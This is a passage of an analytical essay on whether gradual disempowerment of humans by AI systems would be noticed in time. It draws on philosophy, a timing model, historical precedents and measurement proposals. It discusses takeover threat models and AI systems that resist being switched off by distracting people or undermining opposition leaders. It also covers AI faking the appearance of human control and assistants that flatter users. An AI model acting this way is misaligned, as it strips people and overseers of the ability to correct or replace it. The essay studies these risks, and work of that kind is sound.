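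Rowland's change makes the answers more informative. In Weijers's version, Boris's machine life was so much more enjoyable that someone could choose it and still think reality worth something. When Rowland made the two lives equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. But they couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a serious mistake. Without that option, even someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should choose reality if she gives up no pleasure by doing so, in case she is wrong. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference.

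Most people therefore seem to give reality some weight, though perhaps not much. This conflicts with (b), which gives reality none, but it is not enough to make an unfelt loss grave, and premise 1 is about grave declines.

People who enter the machine also lose much more than influence. The effect of family and friends in the 2018 experiment suggests that people refuse partly because they don't want to leave the people they love, and gradual disempowerment doesn't require them to leave anyone. People also object less when they can stay in the real world. When Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, the share in favour rose from 29 to 53 per cent.

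Inglis (2021) asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being, rather than just one person, connected to a machine that produced constant pleasure but no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent thought this was a good future that people should try to bring about. Some may have imagined that it would be boring, or judged its morality rather than the well-being it would bring. Still, many people who would accept pleasure for themselves might not want it to be all that humanity had left.

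### How Crisp and Bramble defend hedonism

In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp argues that the experience machine is a distraction. He imagines a more sophisticated one that connects everybody to the same virtual world. People there make real choices, form friendships and overcome obstacles they didn't invent. Climbing the virtual Kilimanjaro takes as much planning and skill as climbing the one in Tanzania. If such lives seem no worse than ours, it is hard to see why being in the physical world should matter in itself.

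Crisp thinks the main question is whether anything besides pleasure is good for people. We can ask this without a machine by comparing two people with equal pleasure, only one of whom knows a great deal. Crisp also doubts our intuitions about such cases. According to *Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007), one of his main arguments is that the way human values evolved casts some doubt on the independent value of accomplishment and authenticity. If our ancestors did better by admiring successful hunters, we might admire accomplishment today whether or not it is good in itself. This is a reason to trust the intuition that accomplishment is good in itself less, but it doesn't prove the intuition false.

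People's influence over their world doesn't depend on whether that world is real. The inhabitants of Crisp's shared virtual world could govern themselves, while people in a physical town might have no say over anything. Someone who agrees with Crisp that virtual mountains are as good as real ones can still think that the townspeople lack something the virtual world's inhabitants have.

In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016), Ben Bramble starts from the experience requirement. He distinguishes having a pleasure from being aware of it, and stresses the value of variety. Some of his other replies, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports them, are weaker. For example, he argues that computers are too primitive to provide the full pleasures of love and friendship. This changes Nozick's example, because Nozick told readers to assume that the machine provides these pleasures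 perfectly.

Bramble's hedonism is less useful to a defender of the rejoinder than it might seem. If people can have pleasures without being aware of them, they can presumably also miss out on pleasures without noticing. A man who spends forty years on excellent but similar AI-made thrillers may report that he is perfectly happy, although his experience is much poorer than if he had also sung in a choir and raised a daughter. He doesn't feel the loss, but it has affected his experience, so (a) is false in his case.

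### What a hedonist could still regret

Nothing in (b) restricts it to people alive today, and (a) has to hold for everyone the loss ever affects. If people lose influence in 2050 and stay comfortable, but their great-grandchildren suffer because nobody can change a harmful system, the loss does affect experience. In that case (a) is false, even if nobody alive in 2050 felt the loss.

Comfort that depends on another's goodwill may also be less secure than comfort people can defend. Suppose two towns run by AI systems are equally pleasant today, but residents of only one can replace the systems if they fail. In the other, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the systems will stop providing for residents, so the chance of this happening within fifty years is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 per cent. Even a hedonist choosing a town for her children would pick the first.

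The 2 per cent is invented, and how secure such comfort would be is a separate question, but the point about value holds for any risk above zero. If the systems in the second town happen never to fail, a strict hedonist must conclude that its residents were lucky but no worse off. Nobody could have known this at the time, so a defender of the rejoinder can hope that (a) is true but can't rely on it while the risk lasts.

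### The kindly master

Other objections don't depend on anyone's experience getting worse. Philip Pettit, whose view of domination Bales uses, argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices. He uses the example of a slave whose kindly master lets her do whatever she likes. Pettit thinks she is unfree because she can do as she likes only while her master allows it, though she would count as free if freedom only meant that nobody gets in your way.

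Pettit later supported this with an argument that starts from Isaiah Berlin's view that a prisoner can't free himself by learning to want only what his cell contains. Pettit added that the prisoner can't free himself by ingratiating himself with the jailer either, because even if the jailer opens the door, the prisoner still depends on the jailer's mood.

Matthew Kramer objects with the example of a giant who is strong and clever enough to rule his neighbours but hates the idea and lives alone in the hills. Kramer denies that the giant's power makes them less free, because the chance that he will interfere is negligible. Ian Carter also thinks freedom depends on what others are likely to prevent, including combinations of actions. A slave who has to flatter her master may be able to go out or to speak her mind, but not both, because he will keep her in if she speaks her mind. She is less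 free than her neighbour because her master would stop her from doing both, not merely because he has power.

Kramer and Carter's view supports the rejoinder less than one might expect. They hold that people are unfree to do something if others would stop them, even if they never want to try. If AI systems would block any attempt to replace them, residents already lack the freedom to replace them, though they may never feel the lack. Kramer's giant supports the claim that residents have lost nothing only if the systems would step aside when asked. In that case, Pettit would probably ask whether the residents could make the systems step aside or could only hope they would.

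Niko Kolodny objects that Pettit's standard condemns too much. Any large enough group of your fellow citizens could join together and enslave you, and no constitution can remove that possibility, because the people who enforce the constitution could join in. If power alone is enough for domination, everyone is always dominated. Kolodny thinks the slave's complaint is about being inferior to another person. His account would cover residents when a few rich owners direct their systems. It is less clear whether it covers systems that nobody directs, such as a supply chain, because there may be no person to whom the residents are inferior. Pettit's account has a similar difficulty, because it also requires an agent who has the power.

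These are theories of freedom rather than of well-being, so people can accept (b) and still think that the slave has lost something. Even if (c) is true and nobody is worse off, something bad may still have happened. Crisp notes in the 2003 draft that hedonism about well-being is compatible with other values, such as moral or aesthetic ones. To conclude that an unfelt loss can't be a catastrophe, a defender of the original argument also needs the premise that nothing is bad unless it is bad for someone. Many hedonists accept this premise, but it doesn't follow from (b).

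### Lost potential in four possible worlds

The standard definitions of existential catastrophe don't mention how anyone feels. Nick Bostrom (2013) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life early, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He included unrecoverable dystopias, even ones their inhabitants want, if those inhabitants have badly misjudged what they could have had instead. Kulveit and colleagues cite Ord for their view that even relative disempowerment would be a loss of this kind.

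A definition can't settle what is valuable. Lost potential matters only if some of the lost futures would have been better, and to a hedonist a future is better only if it contains more happiness. She may still find that the loss is huge. If people could have settled thousands of planets and never do, billions of happy lives may never begin. But Nagel thinks that never existing isn't bad for the person who would have lived. The fact that Beethoven had no children may have been sad for him or for the world, but it was no misfortune for the children he never had. A hedonist who wants the world to contain as much happiness as possible would still count the missing lives as a loss, even though nobody is worse off.

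Clarke's four possible end states show how much depends on the world in question.

| End state | Is anyone's experience worse? | Has humanity lost potential? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow extinction | Probably, as they lose the means to live | Yes, all of it |
| Addictive virtual realities, without disease or freedom | It depends on how "unrewarding" those realities feel | Yes, unless they can leave |
| Some human influence, and 1 per cent of the cosmic endowment | Not compared with today | Yes, if the other 99 per cent would have made the future much better |
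| Worthwhile lives, with people still correcting the AI systems' goals | No, most lives are better than today | Some, because they still miss part of the endowment |

Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be a catastrophe, so the case against it doesn't depend on whether an unfelt loss is still a loss. In the last world, people hardly lose influence at all, since they still correct the systems' goals when those goals go wrong.

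(b) makes the most difference in the virtual realities. If people there feel bored or trapped, even a strict hedonist will agree that they are badly off. If they enjoy every day, a hedonist may rate their world above ours, while Nagel could compare them to the contented man with the brain injury. If they share their virtual world and accomplish things in it together, Crisp might see nothing wrong with its being virtual, but Clarke's description leaves little room for accomplishment.

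The third world, which Clarke thinks is closest to what Christiano had in mind, best supports the rejoinder. Its inhabitants are better off than people are today and keep some influence over the future, but 99 per cent of the resources go to other purposes, which is a loss compared with what people might have achieved. How serious that loss is depends on whether those resources would have supported trillions more good lives or only given everyone a larger garden. It also depends on what the AI systems do with them, because Bostrom's definition concerns intelligent life that began on Earth, which doesn't have to be human.

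## Does the comfort last, and is it too late when it ends?

A defender of the hard-floor rejoinder can grant that people may lose their influence painlessly, but reply that their comfort won't last long afterward. This reply doesn't depend on any view of what makes a life good. She expects people to notice and act once food runs short. Her case rests on premise 4, the claim that people who act will still be able to act effectively. That depends on whether food runs short before they lose the ability to do so.

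### A condition on timing

Let t_F be the time when people's welfare falls through the felt floor, so that they know from their own lives that something is badly wrong. Let t_R be the point of no return, after which they could not recover their influence even if they all agreed to try. Let d be the time they need to agree on a response and carry it out. The rejoinder succeeds only if

t_F + d < t_R.

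In this invented example, people start with 90 per cent leverage, where 100 per cent would mean that the economy and the state stop completely without them. Their leverage halves every five years as AI systems take over their work, and below 10 per cent it is too weak to force anyone to do anything. Their welfare grows by 3 per cent a year for 20 years and then falls by 6 per cent a year. They cross the felt floor when their welfare falls to half its starting level.

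After t years, leverage is 90 × 2^(−t/5) per cent. It reaches 10 per cent when 2^(t/5) = 9, so t_R is 5 × log₂ 9, or about year 16. Welfare peaks in year 20 at 1.03^20, or 1.81 times its starting level, and takes almost 21 more years to fall to 0.5, so t_F is about year 41.

| Year | Welfare (start = 1) | Leverage, halving every 5 years | Leverage, halving every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% | 90% |
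| 10 | 1.34 | 23% | 57% |
| 16 | 1.60 | 9.8% | 43% |
| 20 | 1.81 | 5.6% | 36% |
| 30 | 0.97 | 1.4% | 23% |
| 41 | 0.49 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 48 | 0.32 | 0.1% | 9.8% |

With the faster decline, people pass the point of no return, t_R, while they are 60 per cent richer than at the start and still getting richer. Even if they responded as soon as their welfare stopped rising, they would be four years too late. If leverage of only 1 per cent were enough to force a change, t_R would move to about year 32, still eight years before they cross the floor.

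How fast leverage declines matters more. If it halves every 15 years, t_R is about year 48, and people are in time if they respond within about seven years of crossing the floor. If they need ten years to respond, they are in time only if leverage takes at least about 16 years to halve.

The example treats welfare and leverage as independent, but in most accounts of gradual disempowerment people lose their comfort because they have lost their leverage. This favours the pessimist, because the loss of leverage comes first, but comfort can start to decline long before all the leverage is gone. If governments and firms treat people worse as soon as their leverage slips, as an employer might treat a weakened union, people will feel the effects while they still have some leverage.

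In a simple model of wages in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise as machines take over more tasks, then collapse before the machines can do everything. Rising wages would reassure workers while they were becoming less necessary. The collapse would then be a very clear warning, at a time when firms still needed some human work.

Some people who worry about gradual disempowerment have guessed when it might happen. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher known as Davidad, who expected an irrecoverable loss of control within 1 to 5 years but human extinction only after 10 to 20, partly because robotics is difficult. Mowshowitz found this plausible and thought the point of no return might already have passed. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who put a 40 per cent chance on humanity ceding control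 between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction between 2040 and 2050.

These guesses differ a good deal, but in all of them people lose control years before they die. They are weak evidence because they come from people who already expected disaster and who measured nothing. They also concern death, while hunger could begin much earlier. Still, if Davidad's reason is right, AI systems could take over decisions made at a desk well before they can run farms and power stations without people. People would stay fed in the meantime because somebody still needed them to do that work.

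### Why the comfort might end

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a comfortable population could become desperate, mainly because of competition for land, energy and raw materials. One of them, David Duvenaud, said in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that nearly all goods and services would first become cheaper and better. Things might then be "kind of OK" for a long time, because people would have little power but nobody would have much reason to take more from them. In his account, the frightening phase begins once the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource becomes scarce again. Duvenaud doesn't claim to know whether that would be land, energy or something else.

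Repeated doubling can cause a sudden shortage. Suppose machines use a thousandth of the usable land and double their use every two years. After 18 years about half the land is still free, and two years later it has all been taken. Buyers who saw this coming would push up the price of land earlier, but a family that owned its house might take the rising price as good news.

People could also lose the argument about whether they deserve their share. Duvenaud imagines living with his family and perhaps a hundred other people on an acre of land, in what we would now consider unimaginable luxury. In his scenario, the government, or the rest of the economy, comes to see this as criminally decadent because the same land and energy could support millions of virtual beings it finds more sympathetic than a few old-fashioned humans.

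Duvenaud expects people to lose the competition for political power faster than the competition for land, which would put t_R before t_F. He expects this partly because protest could hasten the loss of political power. He argues that a state can tolerate today's level of civil disobedience because most people have jobs to go to. In his view, if 30 or 40 per cent of the population had nothing but free time, a state that allowed the same freedom to protest would collapse, so it would restrict protest. It would also have less reason to let people move around freely, since it would no longer need them to get to work.

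Defenders of premise 4 count on responses like early protest, but on Duvenaud's account an early protest could provoke the measures that make later protests useless. This argument assumes that the government can already impose those measures. If its police and soldiers are still human, a protest by a third of the population might well succeed.

Life on government transfers could also lengthen d. If everyone lives on a fixed pot of money, one group can gain only if another loses, and Duvenaud compares the recipients to baby birds cheeping for the same food. People who have to argue that their neighbours deserve less will find it harder to organise with them. Duvenaud accepts that recipients could instead share an interest in pressing for a bigger pot.

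Duvenaud calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and says he has no conclusive argument that people would end up with nothing. His historical comparison is also less alarming than his forecast. English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs, but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. A descendant with a smaller house and no seat in Parliament has lost much of the family's influence but is still far from feeling material hardship.

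### The price of keeping people comfortable

The best reason to think the comfort could last is that it might take only a tiny share of a growing economy's output. Suppose that keeping everyone comfortable costs as much as the whole world economy produces now. If the economy grows by 30 per cent a year, that amount falls to a thousandth of output after about 26 years and a millionth after about 53. At 10 per cent a year, it takes about 72 years to fall to a thousandth. In the very long run the share could be smaller still. A civilisation that had surrounded the Sun with collectors could leave us our daylight by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's light.

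But that argument is strongest once the machine economy has left Earth. Until then, people occupy much of the land it could use, since farms alone cover nearly half of the world's habitable land. Leaving people in place may therefore hold back the machine economy most at an intermediate stage, when machines have filled the empty sites but can't yet expand beyond Earth. If no one is evicted during that stage, there is little reason to evict anyone afterwards.

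Somebody also has to pay for the comfort. Suppose the economy consists of a thousand AI-run companies of equal size, and keeping people comfortable costs a thousandth of its output. If all the companies contribute equally, each gives up only a thousandth of its income. If only one is willing to pay, it has to spend everything it earns, and its competitors soon replace it.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, describes a similar case in which many AIs compete in a massive industrial race and can't coordinate, and any one of them that tried to keep people alive would lose a substantial fraction of its resources. Greenblatt is writing about AIs that have taken over, but gradual disempowerment also involves competition that nobody controls. For competition to end people's comfort, though, supporting them must also be expensive. If it took a millionth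 of total output, one of a thousand equal-sized companies could support everyone with a thousandth of its income. A state that could still collect taxes would solve the problem even at a higher cost.

Rich countries already support many people who don't work, such as children, pensioners and people who are too ill, but most of them are protected by the leverage of people who do. Pensioners vote, but they also have children who work, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to be old themselves one day. A fully automated economy would have no such workers, so we can't conclude from today's support that rich countries would support everyone in the same way.

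Generous owners might pay to keep everyone comfortable. If comfort for everyone costs a thousandth of output, owners who control 1 per cent of the economy could pay for it with a tenth of their income. It seems quite likely that at least a few very rich people would rather do that than watch billions starve. But for the comfort to last, they would have to keep control of their wealth in an economy they didn't understand, and pass it on to heirs who felt the same way.

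If the comfort lasts, t_F never arrives. This would be far better for people than hunger, but it doesn't support the rejoinder, which depends on hunger serving as a warning. People could pass the point of no return and live well for centuries without falling below the floor.

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, replies that humans would fight back in Greenblatt's industrial race, so explosive industrial growth is unlikely to kill them as a side effect. He argues that this could happen only if they lost all their power almost instantly. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction.

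Levin is probably right about people who still have power when industry begins to hurt them. But comfortable people have little reason to fight while they are losing power, so the loss could take thirty years and still be complete before the harm starts.

### How long the middle could last

Commenters on Christiano's post discussed at length what happens between the first loss of control and the end. Carl Shulman complained that readers would think the whimper story involved no robot armies. He cited a Vox article that took Part I to be about human irrelevance rather than conquest. He said that badly aligned AI systems would in fact end up controlling military force that even a united humanity couldn't overcome.

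Christiano agreed that a robot takeover would follow, but he didn't think it was the important part. He thought the last chance to avert disaster comes earlier, while the videos people use to check on AI systems still look fine. By the time robots are killing everyone, "the ship is so sailed". That is why he wrote Part I about the earlier period.

He also admitted that this made Part I misleading, because the period might seem very short to an onlooker. He expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before extremely fast technological growth, and thought the takeover might follow within about a year. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun, in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048 and 2049.

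A comfortable period that short makes the problem of d much worse. A country that votes every four years might not hold an election before the period ended. In the more hopeful version of the worked example, leverage halves every 15 years and people have about seven years to respond. If everything in the example happened ten times as fast, they would have about eight months, and a faster economy would not by itself make parliaments and courts ten times as fast.

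People might fail to act in time even if they were still strong enough to win. Christiano thought failure would come before a robot army could defeat a unified humanity, because there are easier ways to fail than losing a straightforward war. For example, military leaders might issue an order and find that nobody carries it out. Shulman agreed that humanity isn't unified in practice, so AI systems could act earlier.

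Shulman doubted that the middle state would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo such things, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine an exception in which AI systems took over the United States and China, Japan's AI systems stayed under human control, and both kinds of country survived.

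Shulman's first point is the most promising answer to the problem of d, because the technology that speeds up the danger could also speed up the response. Rohin Shah also thought that people could use AI to reason better. But another commenter, SoerenMind, pointed out that a somewhat aligned system may aim at the wrong thing when people ask it to solve alignment. The plan is most plausible if people can check the system's answers, but Christiano's story is about problems that have become too complicated for people to check.

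Even if the middle state is unstable, people may not feel it when it ends. "Near-total loss of control over the future" describes who makes the decisions, and AI systems could make all of them and still leave people with warm houses and good food.

### Why a late response might fail

Clarke asked why people who saw that something was wrong wouldn't fix it, and described five mechanisms that could lock them in. The first three mostly delay a response, which makes d longer.

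The first mechanism is short-term competition. Clarke imagines a police chief who realises that his department's predictive algorithm leads to biased policing. If he stops using it, reported crime will probably rise and his career will suffer, while other chiefs carry on as before. The second is regulatory capture, in which those who profit from a system influence the people meant to control it. Clarke's example is Facebook, which spent 17 million dollars lobbying the US government in 2019 while regulators were trying to restrain it. The third is honest disagreement over whether anything is wrong, which makes it harder for people to act together.

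Hunger would weaken the third mechanism and probably the first, because voters might well forgive a police chief for missing his targets during a famine. It would weaken capture less, since the people who benefit from the system may be the last to go hungry.

The fourth mechanism is dependence. Clarke argues that if most doctors, lawyers and managers are AIs, countries will save money by closing most of the schools that train people for those jobs. A country that wanted its human doctors back would then need around ten years to train the first of them, and would have to find people who could still teach. Dependence therefore lengthens d every year, and eventually it also determines t_R, because a country can't switch off systems it would collapse without.

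The fifth mechanism is opposition from the AI systems. If a system's score depends on how safe people feel, switching it off lowers the score, so a capable system has a reason to prevent that. Its methods would depend on how general it is. A police AI that has to minimise complaints by the end of the day might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it would gain nothing from a campaign lasting years. A more general system could distract people with other issues, cut funding for research into better AI or undermine opposition leaders. In a reply, Shah said that, of the five mechanisms, dependence and opposition were his main reasons for expecting lock-in.

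Farming is Clarke's example of dependence. According to some researchers, early farmers had more epidemics, harder physical work and a poorer diet than the hunter-gatherers before them, though Clarke notes that the evidence from skeletons is disputed. But farming supported larger populations, which displaced their neighbours. After some generations the farmers couldn't have gone back, because there were too many of them to live by foraging and they had probably lost some of the skills. If this account is right, people suffered the harm for thousands of years without being able to reverse it. But the example is a poor test of whether people would notice a decline, because the change was too slow for any farmer to compare the two ways of life at first hand.

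Clarke isn't sure, but he suspects that faster change from AI would make things worse, because institutions move slowly even after people demand action. A quick decline is easier to notice, and he thinks people might have done more about climate change if its effects had appeared sooner. But if a decline is too quick, the first clear warning may come too late.

All of Clarke's precedents are cases in which people became stuck, and he left the search for cases in which they didn't to future work. Britain's first industrial revolution may be one. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI models, describes how real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 although output per worker rose quickly. Workers knew they were badly off, and some smashed the machines they blamed, but later generations did much better.

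This supports the rejoinder, since people felt the hardship directly and their society recovered. But factory owners needed workers throughout, so the workers kept the leverage that made recovery possible. Irwin and colleagues draw the more pessimistic lesson that forty years is a long time to wait. If people took that long to respond to AI, the rejoinder would fail even on the hopeful reading of the example.

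### The Māori and the British

Clarke's closest precedent is the colonisation of New Zealand. In 1769 only the Māori lived there, and by 1872 the British had a large say in the country's future. Clarke argues that each tribe had good reason to trade land for guns and metal tools, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade also made the Māori better off at first. About 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, knowing that it would bring more settlers. In 1848, by Clarke's figures, the British bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. They later broke agreements about how they would use the land they had bought, confiscated more under a law of 1863, and fought the Māori in the New Zealand Wars.

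The general course of events is not in dispute, but the Māori didn't lose control in comfort. Muskets and imported diseases killed a large part of the population, much of it before the confiscations began. The chiefs had also been misled about the treaty they signed. In the English text they gave up sovereignty, while the Māori text used a word closer to "governance" and promised them full authority over their lands.

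Many Māori soon saw what was happening. Hōne Heke, one of the first chiefs to sign the treaty, turned against British authority within five years, and he and his followers cut down the British flagstaff at Kororāreka four times. In 1858 several tribes chose a Māori king, partly to stop the sale of land. Around the same time, settlers began to outnumber the Māori. The Māori still held most of the North Island, and the British needed thousands of soldiers to invade the king's territory in the Waikato in 1863.

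The Māori case is better evidence against premise 4 than against premise 1. The Māori did not need a famine to notice that they were losing land and authority. They agreed on a response and fought well, but the other side could bring in more settlers and soldiers than they could resist. If there was a point of no return, it is hard to date, but it may have come before the king movement started, when settlers were already arriving faster than the tribes could unite.

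The Māori case also gives some support to the view that people would notice. The Māori recognised the danger because they could see the settlers, surveyors and fences. Shah found the comparison with AI surprisingly close, but citizens would see nothing as obvious if their government quietly stopped depending on them.

### Oil wealth without taxpayers

Oil-funded states come closest to showing how a government treats people whose work it doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues use these rentier states as a comparison and say their governments can spend the oil money to keep the loyalty of important groups such as the elite and the army. Irwin and colleagues go much further and claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty" because their governments have no reason to look after them.

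The poverty claim comes without a figure and is almost certainly false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. The World Bank classes both as high-income countries. Output per person is over 30,000 dollars a year in Saudi Arabia and over 20,000 in Oman, compared with more than 80,000 in Norway. Averages can hide a lot of poverty, and both countries have some. But both give their citizens free schooling and healthcare, and a large share of Saudi citizens with jobs work for the state. The people with the least security are often migrant workers, who aren't citizens and make up about two fifths of each country's population.

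The real Gulf states are more relevant to comfortable disempowerment than the Gulf that Irwin and colleagues describe. Freedom House, a US organisation, scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties. It gives Norway nearly 100, Oman about 25 and Saudi Arabia fewer than 10. Saudi citizens have no national elections, but most have lived far better than their grandparents did. In both Gulf countries, material comfort has coexisted with very little political influence for about half a century.

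Gulf rulers have good reasons to keep paying, however. Citizens pay no income tax, but they can still revolt, and the soldiers and police are human, often with relatives among the people they would have to suppress. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, the Saudi king announced about 130 billion dollars of new spending on jobs, housing and benefits, so his subjects evidently still had some leverage. A ruler with automated security forces would have less reason to be generous, so the Gulf states don't show how long comfort would last if people had no leverage.

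The hopeful case is Norway, which found its oil in 1969, long after it had become a democracy, and whose government saved much of the money in a fund now worth over 300,000 dollars per citizen. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives. But Norway is a single case, and most of its adults still work and pay tax. Irwin and colleagues likewise argue that governments should pass taxes on AI early, while they still have reasons to care about citizens.

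Venezuela fits Irwin and colleagues' description much better, and it is a hard case for premise 4. Its economy collapsed in the 2010s, and many people went hungry. They knew it, whatever the government said, and they protested in huge numbers in 2014, 2017 and 2019. More than seven million people eventually left the country. But the army stayed loyal through all three waves, and the government remained in power.

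## How a loss of influence could be noticed without hardship

People can discover that something has gone wrong without going hungry, by reasoning about where a change is leading, measuring it, or comparing their lives with other people's. If they can detect a loss of influence in one of these ways, the detection objection still works without premise 1. But premise 3, the claim that people who know will act, must then hold for a loss that causes no hardship, and worrying data motivates people much less than hunger does.

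In Christiano's whimper story, many people sense that something is wrong, but their push for reform is mostly misdirected. Suppose an AI planning system closes a town's maternity ward, and angry voters elect a mayor who sacks the hospital's managers. The managers had only signed what the system recommended, so the system keeps operating as before. The voters noticed a loss and acted on it, but they didn't know what had taken their influence. Even a critic of the detection objection can accept that people will feel uneasy. The dispute is over whether they can learn enough to act well while action can still work.

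### Reasoning and truthful machines

People could foresee a loss of influence without suffering hardship, by reasoning from the incentives of firms and governments, as Kulveit and colleagues did in their paper. But an argument like this rarely convinces everyone. Davidson found the paper's economic case unconvincing, and voters are unlikely to give up cheap, excellent services over an argument that experts dispute.

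Better reasoners might settle the dispute. Davidson expects leaders with well-aligned AI to have truthful assistants that can warn them when their actions will lead to catastrophe. He also makes the best case he can against this hope. Truthful systems may embarrass the companies that sell them, and customers may prefer assistants that flatter them and their political party. A company that won't admit this to itself could leave even its own staff without a truthful system. A minority would keep warning people, but everyone else would take the warnings as attacks on their own status.

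Davidson doubts that things would go that far. He argues that AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that this truthfulness might carry over to subjects they can't check. But it would have to carry over to claims that are much harder to check than whether an assistant has added up a bill correctly. For example, if an assistant assured people that voters could still replace the planning system, they would have to try replacing it to find out whether that was true.

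### Counting who decides

Measurement could help people notice a loss of influence where argument doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and the state. In the economy, they would track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much those systems spend without supervision. In culture, they would track how much widely consumed content is still created mainly by people, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI have become. For the state, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it, and AI's role in courts, policy and security. They would also track AI's part in lobbying, because lobbying turns economic power into political power.

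Counting the pages of a statute is easier than determining who made a decision. If a manager asks an AI assistant for three suppliers and picks the first on the list, either could count as the decision-maker. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues more broadly that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers who have AI write all their code may have lost control of their software, or they may just be getting more done.

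Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, report that researchers still have no widely accepted metrics for this loss. They propose counting decisive coalitions, which are groups that can settle a decision if their members agree. A coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether they consist of people or AI systems.

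For example, in a five-member committee that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Seats held by AI | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

When an AI system takes one of the five seats, people still hold four, but they lose six of the ten three-member majorities that could settle a vote without an AI system's agreement. A majority still takes three votes however many seats AI systems hold, so someone who tracked only that number would see no change. Once AI systems hold three seats, the two remaining people can't settle a vote on their own.

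People can lose control of a committee even if they hold every seat. Moon and Boudreaux also describe agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options people consider. Suppose all five members are human, but an AI system reduces forty possible sites for a hospital to two. The members can still form ten coalitions, but none can choose any of the thirty-eight sites they never saw. Someone who read only the committee's rules would conclude that people were in full control.

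Most figures available in 2026 measure the growth of AI rather than the loss of human influence. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public statistics on AI investment, firms' use of AI, robots, computing's energy use, and shifts in employment, but makes no claim about what AI has caused. *Tracking AI Influence* is a public website for gathering indicators of AI's role in important parts of society. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how power is shifting among the groups that build AI, use it or are affected by it, and notes that earlier work had paid little attention to measuring this concretely.

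The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to tracking effects on people. Using ratings users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, it found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to become more common, particularly after May 2025. Anthropic released new models around that time, but the researchers couldn't say whether these caused the increase. Different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more.

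### Who reads the meter?

People cannot observe any of these indicators directly, so they have to rely on whoever calculates them. Christiano included the appearance of prosperity among the goals that AI systems would optimise, and the appearance of human control is just as easy to measure. Suppose a regulator fines companies whose AI systems make more than half of their major decisions. A company can have a director sign every AI recommendation, which will raise its reported share of human decisions to 100 per cent without changing anything else.

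A regulator could test whether the director is doing more than signing by sending her contracts she ought to reject. This method was proposed for human overseers in the forum post on measurement. If she approves nineteen out of twenty absurd contracts, her approval is a very weak check. One commenter thought such tests would catch many failures but miss cases where staff recognise a bad decision and don't stop it because they fear legal liability, or raise it too slowly to make a difference.

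These tests only help if the people who run them don't depend on the system they are testing. The evidence from Claude conversations doesn't meet that condition, since Anthropic, Claude's developer, held the data and a language model did the grading. The results may still be right, and Anthropic did publish findings unflattering to its product. But outsiders can't repeat the count without access to the conversations, and a company with worse findings could choose not to publish them.

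Some measures are harder to manipulate. For example, an inspector can meter a data centre's electricity use without asking the AI systems inside it. But she can't learn from the meter whether those systems are curing diseases or pursuing something nobody wants. The figures that are easiest to verify are often the least informative about influence, because influence depends on what would happen if people chose differently.

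### Asking people whether they have a say

If official indicators are unreliable, researchers can ask people directly. The American National Election Studies have asked Americans since 1952 whether they have a say in what the government does and whether public officials care what people like them think. In 1960, about a quarter agreed that officials didn't care much. By the late 1970s, about half did, although real output per person had grown by about 50%. Americans could evidently feel less heard while getting richer.

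That series also shows how hard survey trends can be to interpret. Agreement reached roughly two thirds in 1994, but some of the later rise probably comes from a change in wording. According to *Public Offices Don't Care*, which follows this question over time, most earlier surveys used a statement beginning "I don't think", while the 1990 survey and those from 1994 onwards simply stated that officials don't care much. When ANES briefly returned to the old wording in 1992, agreement fell to about half. The earlier rise is more reliable, but it coincided with Vietnam and Watergate, so it may reflect disillusionment with particular governments as well as any real loss of influence.

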